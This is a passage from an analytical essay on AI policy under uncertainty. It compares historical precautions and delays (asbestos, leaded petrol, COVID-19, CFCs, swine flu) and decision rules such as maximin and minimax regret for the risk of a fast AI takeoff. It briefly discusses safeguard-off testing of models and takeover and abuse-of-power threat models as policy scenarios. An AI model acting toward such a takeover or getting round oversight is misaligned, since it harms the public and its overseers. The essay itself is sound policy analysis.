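
Kapoor and Narayanan don't estimate what the US controls on encryption cost, but the evidence available at the time suggests the controls were an overreaction. Programmers abroad could write encryption software just as strong, so the controls removed little of the danger. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the US government, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm and recommended loosening the controls, but the government kept most of them for several more years.

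Some of the damage outlived the rules, which were meant to help the police. To sell abroad, American companies had shipped versions of their software with keys short enough to crack, and many web servers still accepted those weak keys 15 years after the law stopped requiring them. In 2015 researchers disclosed two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that tricked up-to-date browsers and servers into using the old export-grade encryption.

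### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some of them worried that a laboratory bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked other scientists to postpone certain experiments with this recombinant DNA. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that were stricter for experiments thought to be more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued similar guidelines in 1976.

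The guidelines hindered some useful work. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took a team to a British military laboratory because it had the containment the rules required for cloning the human insulin gene. Contamination with rat DNA ruined the experiment. The same year, a team working with Genentech, a young biotechnology company, got bacteria to make human insulin by using synthetic DNA, which the rules on human genes did not cover.

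Researchers tested the fear directly by putting DNA from a mouse cancer virus into laboratory bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its guidelines within three years and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. It did not need an act of Congress to do this because the guidelines were conditions on its grants. Members of Congress had proposed several laws on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none passed.

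James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it. In hindsight he is probably right, since the feared epidemic never came and the bacteria turned out to be harmless. But in 1974 nobody had any data, and a seven-month pause was a small sacrifice for time to think.

### A count of false alarms

Four cases can't show how often precaution goes wrong, and whoever picks them can choose the ones that suit their argument. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to find every case that someone had called needless regulation, and their literature search and expert interviews turned up 88.

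To qualify as what they call a regulatory false positive, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators had to have acted against a suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label. And later evidence had to show, with at least 67 percent confidence, that the activity did not pose that risk. Hansen and Tickner's later chapter lists how they classified each case:

| Category | Cases | Example |
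|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false alarms were the American warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener; American regulators' long reluctance to allow food irradiation; and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in anticipation of a blight that did far less damage than expected. Hansen and colleagues concluded that fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution.

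The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that Hansen and Tickner's criteria were too generous to regulators. He points out that they sometimes called a risk real because scientists knew of no safe level of exposure, or because a study claimed a statistical association. They also treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values. Such criteria can classify a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the review found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but are confident that the number of genuine false alarms would stay small.

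The review found seven real risks for every false alarm, but that ratio leaves out the 32 unsettled cases. If all of them proved to be false alarms, there would be more false alarms than real risks. Four out of 88 is also not the rate at which precautions go wrong, because the sample contains only cases that somebody had complained about.

A bigger problem is that the review classifies cases by whether the risk existed, not by whether the response was worth its cost. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it harmed some sensitive mountain forests, even though a federal assessment found most American forests unaffected. The German nuclear phase-out could never count as a false alarm, since reactors do sometimes melt down. Nor could restrictions on encryption, since criminals do use it. The review is good evidence that regulators rarely act against dangers that don't exist, but much weaker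 evidence about whether their precautions against real dangers cost too much, which is the mistake Narayanan and Kapoor expect from nonproliferation.

Hansen and Tickner also suggest that false alarms do less lasting harm because regulators can catch them quickly. But correction was slow in two of their four cases. Saccharin carried a warning label from the late 1970s until 2000. Regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 and did not approve irradiated spices until 1983.

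### The preparedness paradox

Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers feared that banking, electricity and other systems would fail when the date changed. Governments and companies worldwide are estimated to have spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs. Very little went wrong, although a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for about 150 pregnant women, and the system that processed images from some American spy satellites stopped working for a few days.

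People should have expected a quiet New Year whether the repairs had worked or there had never been much to repair. This is the preparedness paradox, in which a successful precaution removes the evidence that anyone needed it.

Comparing people who prepared with those who did not can help show whether a precaution was needed. The economist John Quiggin and other sceptics noted that countries and small businesses that had done far less had little more trouble. Defenders of the repairs replied that those countries relied less on old software, and that everyone benefited from large suppliers' corrected versions. The same kind of comparison gives a firmer answer for swine flu. The vaccine was not the reason a pandemic was avoided, because the virus did not spread anywhere that winter, even in countries that had vaccinated nobody.

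A fast takeoff might leave no comparison group, since a disaster that began in one company could reach everyone. But people can sometimes find out beforehand what a precaution does by removing it under controlled conditions. Companies preparing for 2000 set the clocks on test machines forward to see which programs crashed. Similarly, AISI tests AI models with their safeguards switched off. Such tests can show that a safeguard is preventing something, but not how often the danger would arise in ordinary use.

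### Costs that ended and costs that lasted

Premise 4 assumes that ending a hedge reverses the losses it caused. In most of these cases, ending the measure prevented further losses but did not reverse the earlier ones.

| Precaution | Overreaction on the evidence of the time? | Cost that ended with the measure | Cost that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccination | Making the vaccine, no; using it at once, probably | Spending on the campaign | Deaths, disability, lawsuits, distrust |
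| Japan's shutdown | Not at first | Higher prices, as reactors restart | Deaths in cold weather |
| Germany's phase-out | Yes | None so far | Deaths from air pollution, loss of the reactors |
| Encryption controls | Yes, by 1996 at the latest | Limits on exports | Weak encryption left in use |
| Recombinant DNA rules | No | Postponed experiments | Little |

Of these precautions, the recombinant DNA rules came closest to being fully reversible, because biologists could run the postponed experiments later and nobody depended on the results in the meantime. Electricity is different because people need it every day, and those who lose one source turn to another that may be more dangerous. A precaution is also easier to reverse if the equipment survives. Japan kept many of its reactors intact and began restarting them under new safety rules in 2015. Germany shut its last three in 2023 and is dismantling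 its plants, so it could not bring them back if it changed its mind.

By this standard, the harm from delaying a training run is fairly recoverable. OpenAI could resume the training it paused for two weeks in August 2026. A rule that took a working diagnostic tool away from hospitals would be more like the nuclear shutdowns, because some patients who fell ill while the tool was unavailable would receive worse care.

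The swine flu campaign is a difficult case for both sides of the AI debate. Vaccinating people before an outbreak is a resilience measure, and the campaign restricted nobody. Yet it caused one of the longer-lasting harms in the table. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* cites the view that it "triggered an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". If so, a defence that people did not need in 1976 weakened later ones. A resilience measure can therefore fail to be no-regret if it is rushed or has side effects.

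Lasting costs also raise the probability at which a precaution is worth taking. Federal and state agencies spent about $125 million on the campaign. According to Hansen and Tickner, the more than 4,100 lawsuits that followed probably cost another $100 million. Using the $225 million total instead of the budget raises the break-even probability for a pandemic like that of 1968 from 7 percent to more than 11 percent, even without counting the people whom the vaccine harmed.

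## Warnings that were acted on too late

Governments have also taken precautions that were too late or too weak. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collects such cases in two volumes, from 2001 and 2013. For the first volume, the editors asked each author when the first credible scientific warning appeared, what regulators did about it, and what their action or inaction cost. Governments took most of a century to deal with asbestos, and as long to deal with leaded petrol, two of the hazards the volumes cover. In early 2020, a delay of only a few weeks in responding to COVID-19 did great harm.

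### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Mining began in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers were making more than 100 products from it. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of the first women to inspect British factories, reported that the dust harmed workers' lungs and that its particles looked jagged, like glass, under a microscope. A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who told him that the nine others in his workroom had all died, most of them at about 30.

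According to Gee and Greenberg in *Asbestos*, nobody checked the man's claim. Murray himself told a government inquiry in 1906 that the disease was less likely than before because factories now took considerable trouble to keep workers from inhaling dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease.

His reassurance was hard to test because asbestos kills slowly. Lung cancer usually appears 20 to 25 years after a worker first inhales the dust, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40. By the time doctors could count the deaths caused by a given level of dust, factories had usually reduced the dust, and their owners could say the danger had passed. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna".

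A government study published in 1930 found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 percent of employees who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. Britain responded in 1931 with the world's first rules on asbestos dust, but officials had prosecuted only two companies under them by 1968. The rules also did not cover the builders and insulation workers who used asbestos products and often breathed more dust than factory workers. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, sometimes after only months of exposure. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998, and the EU did the same a year later.

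Gee and Greenberg expected 250,000 to 400,000 Europeans to die of asbestos diseases over the following 35 years. These deaths cannot all be blamed on delay, because Deane's evidence alone could not have justified a total ban. A Dutch estimate covers only the delay after 1965, by which time the evidence on mesothelioma was widely accepted. If the Netherlands had banned asbestos that year instead of in 1993, it would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected there between 1969 and 2030, or about 1,200 people for each year of delay. A consultancy made the estimate for Greenpeace, which had an interest in a high figure.

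Asbestos also saved lives by insulating theatres against fire and improving car brakes. In 1967 the medical journal The Lancet argued that asbestos "can save more lives than it can possibly endanger". But some American oil refineries had been using mineral wool for insulation since the 1940s, and substitutes for most other uses existed by the 1970s. Gee and Greenberg blame the slow spread of substitutes partly on the industry's cartels and partly on the price of asbestos, which did not include the cost of the diseases it caused.

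### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors was looking for an additive to stop engine "knock", which happens when petrol ignites too early. Its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, chose a lead compound. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang over busy streets. Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that the company had no experimental data.

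In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil laboratory that handled the lead additive for petrol died within days of one another, some after hallucinating. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes the one-day conference that the Surgeon General called in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed the harm. The industry answered that factory workers breathed far more lead than anyone would in the street, and that nobody had shown any harm to the public.

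A committee then studied 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers for seven months. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service never did, and for the next 40 years the companies that made the additive paid for all the research on it.

Those companies also knew of an alternative. In 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol mixed with 30 percent alcohol, and praised the mixture as clean and free of knock. Once General Motors had invested in lead, he and his superior denied that any alternative existed. Alcohol cost more and promised less profit, but a government that required it in 1925 would not have had to give up cars.

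When the US government reconsidered leaded petrol in the early 1970s, both industry and many public health officials opposed action. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, the officials thought that old lead paint was the real danger to children and feared that action on petrol would draw money and attention away from it. Narayanan and Kapoor raise the same objection to AI-specific measures against bioterrorism. In the case of lead, the officials underestimated the danger from petrol. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent.

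The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973. Manufacturers sued, and an appeals court upheld the limits in 1976. Car makers needed unleaded petrol anyway, because lead ruins the catalytic converters they had begun to fit to meet other pollution rules. Without this second reason, the phase-out might have taken even longer. The United States completed it in 1995.

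The average American child's blood contained 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that 99.8 percent of young American children in the late 1970s had more than 5 micrograms per decilitre, the level at which World Health Organization guidelines now call for intervention. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that leaded petrol lowered the combined IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points, or roughly two and a half points per person.

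### COVID-19 and the argument over the curve

The WHO declared the new coronavirus an international emergency on 30 January 2020. On 3 March, when most Western governments had still done little, Tyler Cowen described the dispute between "growthers" and "base-raters" in a column, which he announced in the Marginal Revolution post *The coronavirus debate is splitting into two broad camps* (2020).

The base-raters did not deny that cases were growing exponentially, but they doubted that the curve's parameters would stay constant for long. Cowen cited some research in their favor by the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who had found that reasoning from base rates is often more reliable than expert opinion. Cowen did not claim to know which camp was right, but wrote that his own concerns were rising.

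Alexander uses the COVID-19 episode against Narayanan and Kapoor in his reply for the AI Futures Project. He anticipates the objection that earlier pandemics had made COVID-19 an ordinary, non-speculative risk. He says people did not treat it that way at the time, and objected that predicting a pandemic required unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread outside China as it had inside. He thinks they should have seen that the conditions for a pandemic were in place, because a dangerous virus had already escaped containment in a world connected by trade.

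If infections double every three days, they multiply about fivefold in a week, so the same measures taken a week earlier would shrink the first wave by about 80 percent. Detailed models give smaller effects. In May 2020 researchers at Columbia University estimated that the United States would have had about 36,000 fewer deaths by 3 May, out of roughly 65,000, if it had acted one week earlier, and about 54,000 fewer with two weeks. In 2025 Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic cited modelling which estimated that locking down on 16 March 2020, a week earlier than the country did, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July, or 48 percent.

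Critics doubt that the legal orders made so much difference. Simon Wood, a statistician, worked backward from British deaths and concluded that infections were probably already falling before the lockdown. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records to track visits to American businesses. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, but legal restrictions explained only 7 of them, since most people had stayed home voluntarily. The models also leave out what lockdowns cost, and some of the people an earlier lockdown would have saved might still have died in a later wave, before vaccines arrived. Sweden, which never had a general lockdown, lost far more people than its Nordic neighbours in the spring of 2020 but had one of Europe's lowest rates of excess deaths over the next three years.

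These are good objections to treating any one figure as the effect of a week's delay. But the base-raters' forecast was still wrong, because the virus was spreading as the growthers had feared, and that is why people stayed at home. An official warning in February might have led them to do so sooner, without any legal order.

### The ozone layer

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up and destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans in 1977, several years before most of Europe. In 1985 Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that a hole was opening in the ozone over Antarctica each spring.

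In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The treaty's text included the phrase "precautionary measures", which was apt because scientists still disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. The expedition that produced the strongest evidence against CFCs announced its results two weeks after the signing. As the evidence grew, the parties agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

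Several conditions made this possible. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies could expect to sell the substitutes, which proved affordable. American manufacturers had already stopped using CFCs in spray cans. The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, and that the country would gain even if it acted alone. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer countries pay to comply. A two-thirds majority could tighten existing limits without every country having to ratify them again.

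Even this success came 13 years after the first warning. CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, and scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

| Hazard | First credible warning | Effective action | Interval | Estimated toll or lasting damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | Bans of 1998–99 | About 100 years | 250,000–400,000 future deaths in the EU |
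| Leaded petrol, United States | 1922 | Limits upheld in 1976, phase-out complete in 1995 | 54 to 73 years | 824 million IQ points |
| COVID-19, England | 30 January 2020 | Lockdown on 23 March | 53 days | About 23,000 deaths from the last week alone |
| CFCs | 1974 | Treaty of 1987, later tightened | 13 years | Ozone hole until about 2066 |

### How much these cases tell us about AI

Governments survived each of these hazards and could still change policy. The Netherlands banned asbestos 28 years too late, by Greenpeace's estimate, but the country was still able to count its victims. In the worst version of a fast takeoff, nobody would have the chance to correct a mistake. Someone who fears such a takeoff would therefore expect a late response to do more harm than it did in these cases.

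Deane and Henderson could also point to victims, which the case for a fast takeoff mostly lacks. Deane had seen sick workers, and Henderson spoke seven months after the deaths at Standard Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept early action in both cases without changing their position, since they support regulating harmful uses as they appear. The nearest equivalent for AI is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. As in 1925, the question is whether harm in a special setting predicts harm under ordinary conditions. The industry argued then that ordinary conditions were different, which was a reasonable position but turned out to be wrong.

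COVID-19 is the closest match for the speed of an AI takeoff. On the inquiry's figures, a one-week delay in England led to more than 3,000 deaths for each day of delay. In the Netherlands, it took more than two years of delay on asbestos to cause that many deaths. The harm from a delay depends mostly on how fast the danger grows. This is why the argument from unequal costs relies so heavily on premise 2, that there will be no time to build defences once a takeoff begins.

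But the growthers were extrapolating infections, which were the harm itself. METR's curve shows the length of tasks that AI models can complete, and a base-rater can doubt each of the several steps from there to a disaster. The growthers also needed their curve to hold for only a few more weeks, while a forecaster who expects a takeoff around 2030 needs AI progress to continue for years.

The lead industry's 40-year control of research on lead may be the most useful parallel to AI, because AI companies run many of the tests on their own unreleased models, and outsiders often learn of a danger only if a company reports it. This is a reason to let outsiders inspect those models, and people on both sides of the AI debate can accept it.

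### What a fair sample would contain

The European Environment Agency acknowledges that all 14 cases in its first volume are "false negatives", hazards that governments once regarded as harmless. The editors also wanted false alarms, so they invited industry representatives to submit examples. They discussed several, including some from an American book that listed about 25, but the people who had recommended them would not defend even the strongest half dozen. Most of the chapter authors had taken part in the events they described. Farman wrote the chapter on CFCs, and Greenberg helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. They knew their subjects well but were unlikely to conclude that their own warnings had been excessive.

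A collection of true warnings can show how large the losses from delay were, but not how often warnings are true, which matters just as much. Suppose that acting early on a warning causes a loss of 1, and that ignoring a true one causes a loss of 10. For every warning in a book of true ones, acting early is better. But if only one warning in 20 is true, a government that acts on all 20 loses 20 to avoid losing 10. The swine flu campaign and the nuclear shutdowns have the opposite bias, because people remember them for precautions that look wasteful.

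A fair sample would start from the warnings, not the outcomes. Researchers could take every chemical that one regulator flagged in a given decade, or every new influenza virus that doctors found in people, and record what those giving the warning wanted done and what it would have cost. They would then follow every case, including the forgotten ones, and judge the outcomes by a standard of proof fixed beforehand. For a hazard like asbestos, they would have to wait 40 years or more for the outcome.

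The agency's warnings about mobile phones and head cancer, issued in 2007, 2009 and 2011, would belong in such a sample. In 2024, a review commissioned by the WHO found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, so the warnings may turn out to be false alarms. The review of 88 alleged false alarms cannot replace that sample, because it started from complaints.

### Whether delay usually costs more

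Without such a sample, nobody can say how often late action costs more than early action. One of the agency's editors made one such comparison in slides published by CCCEP (2015), a British centre for climate economics. He put the cost of cleaning up PCBs, a group of persistent industrial chemicals, at €15 billion between 1971 and 2018. REACH, the EU law that makes companies assess the safety of their chemicals, costs €2 to €4 billion over ten years. He concluded that REACH would repay its cost four to seven times over if it prevented one more case like PCBs.

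The argument depends on how likely REACH is to prevent another PCB. On his figures, the law needs a 13 to 27 percent chance of doing so to break even. That seems easy to believe for a law covering some 30,000 untested substances, particularly as his figures for PCBs leave out damage to health and wildlife. It would be much harder to believe for a law aimed at one suspect substance.

The cases on both sides show a pattern, though there are too few to prove it. Delay did harm where damage built up unseen as use of the product spread, and where a substitute was already available, as with asbestos, lead and CFCs. Precaution did harm where it left people with a worse replacement, as when Germany and Japan burned fossil fuels in place of nuclear power. The two groups differ fairly consistently in whether people had a decent alternative, but not in the size of the feared disaster.

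By that measure, requiring AI companies to test and contain their systems looks like the cases where early action would have been worthwhile, since the companies can keep building models. Stopping the development of more capable AI is harder to classify, because nobody has a substitute that offers the same benefits without the danger.

Estimates of a precaution's cost should also be read with their source in mind. In December 1973, industry claimed in a full-page advertisement that removing lead from petrol would waste a million barrels of oil a day. The EPA estimated 30,000. Germany cut the lead in its petrol sooner than other European countries, and the cost to its economy turned out to be insignificant.

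## Choosing a policy without reliable probabilities

Nobody has counted how often early warnings prove true, and forecasters disagree widely about how likely a fast takeoff is. A government choosing an AI policy therefore faces deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for such choices since the 1940s. These rules can lead to different policies even when everyone accepts the same estimates of loss.

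### One table of losses

Suppose a government can rely on resilience alone, add prepared triggers (rules written in advance that take effect only if AI crosses an observable threshold), or adopt broad nonproliferation immediately. The losses below are invented and use the same arbitrary scale as the break-even examples.

| Policy | Loss if AI is normal | Loss if takeoff is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience only | 0 | 100 |
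| Resilience plus prepared triggers | 2 | 60 |
| Broad nonproliferation | 20 | 50 |

The zero represents the best result available in a normal world, which can still include harm. Triggers have a loss of 2 there because someone has to write the rules and run the tests. In a takeoff, triggers take effect later than nonproliferation would have, so their loss is somewhat larger.

For any two of these policies, each is better than the other in one of the two futures. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) describes choosing among such policies as the hard part of deciding under uncertainty. The best policy depends on which future comes true, and nobody knows that, so a planner can only look for a reasonable way to choose.

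### Expected loss

The most widely accepted rule is to multiply each loss by the probability of the future in which it occurs, add the results for each policy, and choose the policy with the lowest total. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, the expected losses are 100p for resilience only, 2 + 58p for triggers and 20 + 30p for nonproliferation. Resilience only is best when p is below about 4.8 percent, triggers from there to about 64 percent, and nonproliferation above that.

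This is expected utility theory applied to losses. Its modern form comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey a few axioms behaves as if maximising expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists the axioms, including transitivity, which requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to purely personal probabilities, so a planner can use the rule without any record of past events.

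Critics doubt that such personal probabilities are always worth acting on. In *We simply do not know*, Harvard's Cass Sunstein cites the philosopher Jon Elster's example that one could get a political scientist to estimate the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would base a decision on the answer. Sunstein asks on what basis anyone could choose between 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent as the probability of horrific harm from AI within 50 years.

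A planner with no idea of the probabilities might use the principle of insufficient reason, which treats every future as equally likely, but the result depends on how the planner divides up the futures. With two futures, a takeoff and a normal world, each gets 50 percent, and triggers have the smallest expected loss, 31. If the planner distinguishes 21 kinds of normal world, the chance of a takeoff falls to one in 22, and resilience only is best. Alexander's 50 percent for statements one knows nothing about has the same flaw. Sunstein calls the principle essentially arbitrary.

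As with break-even probabilities, a planner often needs only a range. A government that is confident only that p lies between 5 and 60 percent should choose triggers and needs no other rule. The other rules matter to governments whose range crosses one of the two thresholds.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Expected loss can quickly turn into something like Pascal's wager. Someone who counts future generations might multiply the table's three takeoff losses by 1,000 and leave the losses in a normal world unchanged. Triggers would then beat resilience once p exceeds about 1 in 20,000, and nonproliferation would beat triggers above about 1 in 560. With a multiplier of a million, nonproliferation would win above about 1 in 560,000.

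If the takeoff loss is infinite, the rule gives no answer, because none of the three policies removes the danger completely and so all three have an infinite expected loss. An infinite loss also violates the axiom of continuity, which requires that for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. Someone who regards the worst outcome as infinitely bad will reject every such gamble.

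Finite values can cause similar trouble if they have no upper limit. In the St Petersburg game, a player flips a coin until it lands heads and receives $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected winnings are infinite, but hardly anyone would pay a large sum to play.

Philosophers have suggested putting an upper limit on utility. According to the encyclopedia, the idea goes back to an argument by Vann McGee. Large losses would still count for a lot, but no loss could count for more than the limit. The drawback is that near the limit, a disaster twice as bad as another would count as hardly any worse.

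Others would treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The difficulty is deciding where to set the threshold, and whether to apply it to the risk over a year or over a century. A government that ignored yearly risks below 1 in 10,000 would ignore a risk of 1 in 20,000 every year, even though that risk adds up to about 0.5 percent over a century.

A third reply is that tiny probabilities lie on both sides, as with the rival religions in Pascal's wager. A restriction might prevent a cure for ageing. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls such improbable gains "miracles" and treats them as the mirror image of worst cases. There is no reason to expect the two to cancel out exactly, but a calculation that includes tiny probabilities on only one side is incomplete.

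The problem hardly arises in the original table, because the probabilities that matter are 4.8 and 64 percent. It does arise when someone defends a policy by assuming a larger loss rather than a higher probability.

### Maximin

Under the maximin rule, which requires no probabilities, the planner chooses the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The policies' worst losses in the table are 100, 60 and 50, so the planner chooses nonproliferation. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended the rule in 1950 for decision-makers who have no probabilities to start from.

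Tiny probabilities are a bigger problem under maximin than under expected loss, because maximin gives the worst future all the weight however unlikely it is. Savage called the rule "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it can lead people to ignore evidence. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, confirms that this happens when doctors use it to choose a treatment after a randomised trial. A government following maximin would likewise keep nonproliferation however many reassuring test results it received, unless those results ruled out a takeoff.

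Defenders of maximin say it applies only in special conditions. The philosopher John Rawls named three: the chooser cannot assign probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for environmental policy. In his example, one option leads to either $100 or being shot, and the other leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, most people would choose the second. Gardiner also requires the threats to be credible, which sensibly excludes fantasies but requires some judgement of probability.

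Sunstein thinks maximin is in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", but he allows exceptions. In his view, the rule makes most sense when the worst case is much worse than the alternatives and the planner gives up little to avoid it. Moving from resilience only to triggers easily meets these conditions, since it reduces the worst loss from 100 to 60 and adds 2 to the loss if AI is normal. Moving from triggers to nonproliferation does not, because it reduces the worst loss by only 10 more and adds another 18 to the loss if AI is normal. Sunstein's version of the rule therefore leads to triggers, while the simple version led to nonproliferation.

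He also describes a society facing many uncertain catastrophes at once. If it spends all it can on eliminating the first, it may have nothing left for dangers that are less terrible but 90 percent likely. He notes that two standard examples for maximin, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date.

There is also a technical reason to doubt maximin. Puppe and Schlag (2006) examined axioms from which the mathematician John Milnor had derived maximin and found that the derivation holds if the possible outcomes in different futures overlap. If every outcome in one future is worse than every outcome in the others, a planner can ignore the bad future without violating the axioms. This is true of the table, where normal losses run from 0 to 20 and takeoff losses from 50 to 100. The axioms alone therefore can't justify maximin here, though this doesn't make it wise to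 ignore a takeoff.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, uses maximin against Narayanan and Kapoor in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He argues that when a technology of uncertain effects poses a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers should choose the approach whose worst outcome is least bad. He calls AI a prime example and cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. The survey Jones used gave medians of 5 and 10 percent for different wordings, so whether most experts gave 10 percent or more depends on how the question was asked.

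Tokson is right that imprecise estimates are no reason to do nothing. But he praises California's vetoed safety bill, which he calls "a small step". Maximin would select the policy that most limits the worst loss, which would hardly be a small step. His argument seems closer to Sunstein's test, which also considers the downsides of the precaution.

### Which catastrophes enter the table

In the example so far, only a takeoff can cause a catastrophe. Suppose broad nonproliferation could also end in an abuse of power, raising its loss if AI is normal from 20 to 120. The worst losses are now 100 for resilience only, 60 for triggers and 120 for nonproliferation, so triggers is the maximin choice.

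Moving the 120 to the takeoff column would not change the choice, because the worst loss from nonproliferation would still be 120. The move might be justified if the coups described by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar require very advanced AI.

Maximin ignores how likely abuse is. If nonproliferation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in abuse, its expected loss in a normal world would rise only from 20 to 20.1, yet under maximin that remote possibility would determine the choice. A critic of triggers could likewise imagine officials invoking them on a false alarm and never giving up their emergency powers. If that loss were 130, the planner would return to resilience only. Each side can defeat the others' policies by imagining a worse outcome, so the quality of maximin's recommendation depends on which catastrophes are listed.

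Nobody can list every possible future for AI. Manski notes that decision theory assumes the planner has such a list, and so covers only "known unknowns". *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that this assumption fails for frontier AI, the most advanced models, because even the events that need probabilities are partly unknown. It proposes alternating between inventing plausible catastrophes in a structured way and estimating a loss and a probability for each. This should produce a better list than advocates would write on their own. But a group that imagines only AI disasters will still omit disasters caused by the response to them, so at least one team should study the harm that restrictions could cause.

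### Minimax regret

Savage proposed an alternative to maximin in 1951. The regret of a policy in a given future is the difference between its loss and the smallest loss that any available policy would have had in that future. The planner chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

minimise, over policies a, the maximum over futures s of [L(a, s) − min L(b, s)],

where L(a, s) is the loss from policy a in future s, and the inner minimum is taken over all available policies b.

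| Policy | Regret if AI is normal | Regret if takeoff is fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience only | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Resilience plus prepared triggers | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Broad nonproliferation | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The planner chooses triggers. Including the abuse of power in the comparison doesn't change that choice, because it only raises the largest regret from nonproliferation to 120. Minimax regret suits the argument from unequal costs better than maximin because it counts both overreaction and underreaction as errors and takes the size of each into account.

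Manski recommends it for medicine for a similar reason. Conventional tests of a new treatment fix the chance of wrongly adopting it at 5 percent and the chance of wrongly rejecting it at 10 to 20 percent. Nothing in the theory justifies those figures, and they don't reflect how much patients would lose from each mistake.

The rule can also favour a mixture. Manski has shown that a planner who follows it will often give some patients one treatment and the rest another, so that a mistake about either treatment affects only some of them. If policies could be blended like this, with each part having a proportionate effect, the best blend of resilience only and nonproliferation would have a largest regret of about 14, which is still higher than that of triggers. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about halfway policies therefore hold up in this example. AI policies are also harder to blend than treatments,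 because one exempt company could start a takeoff that affects everyone.

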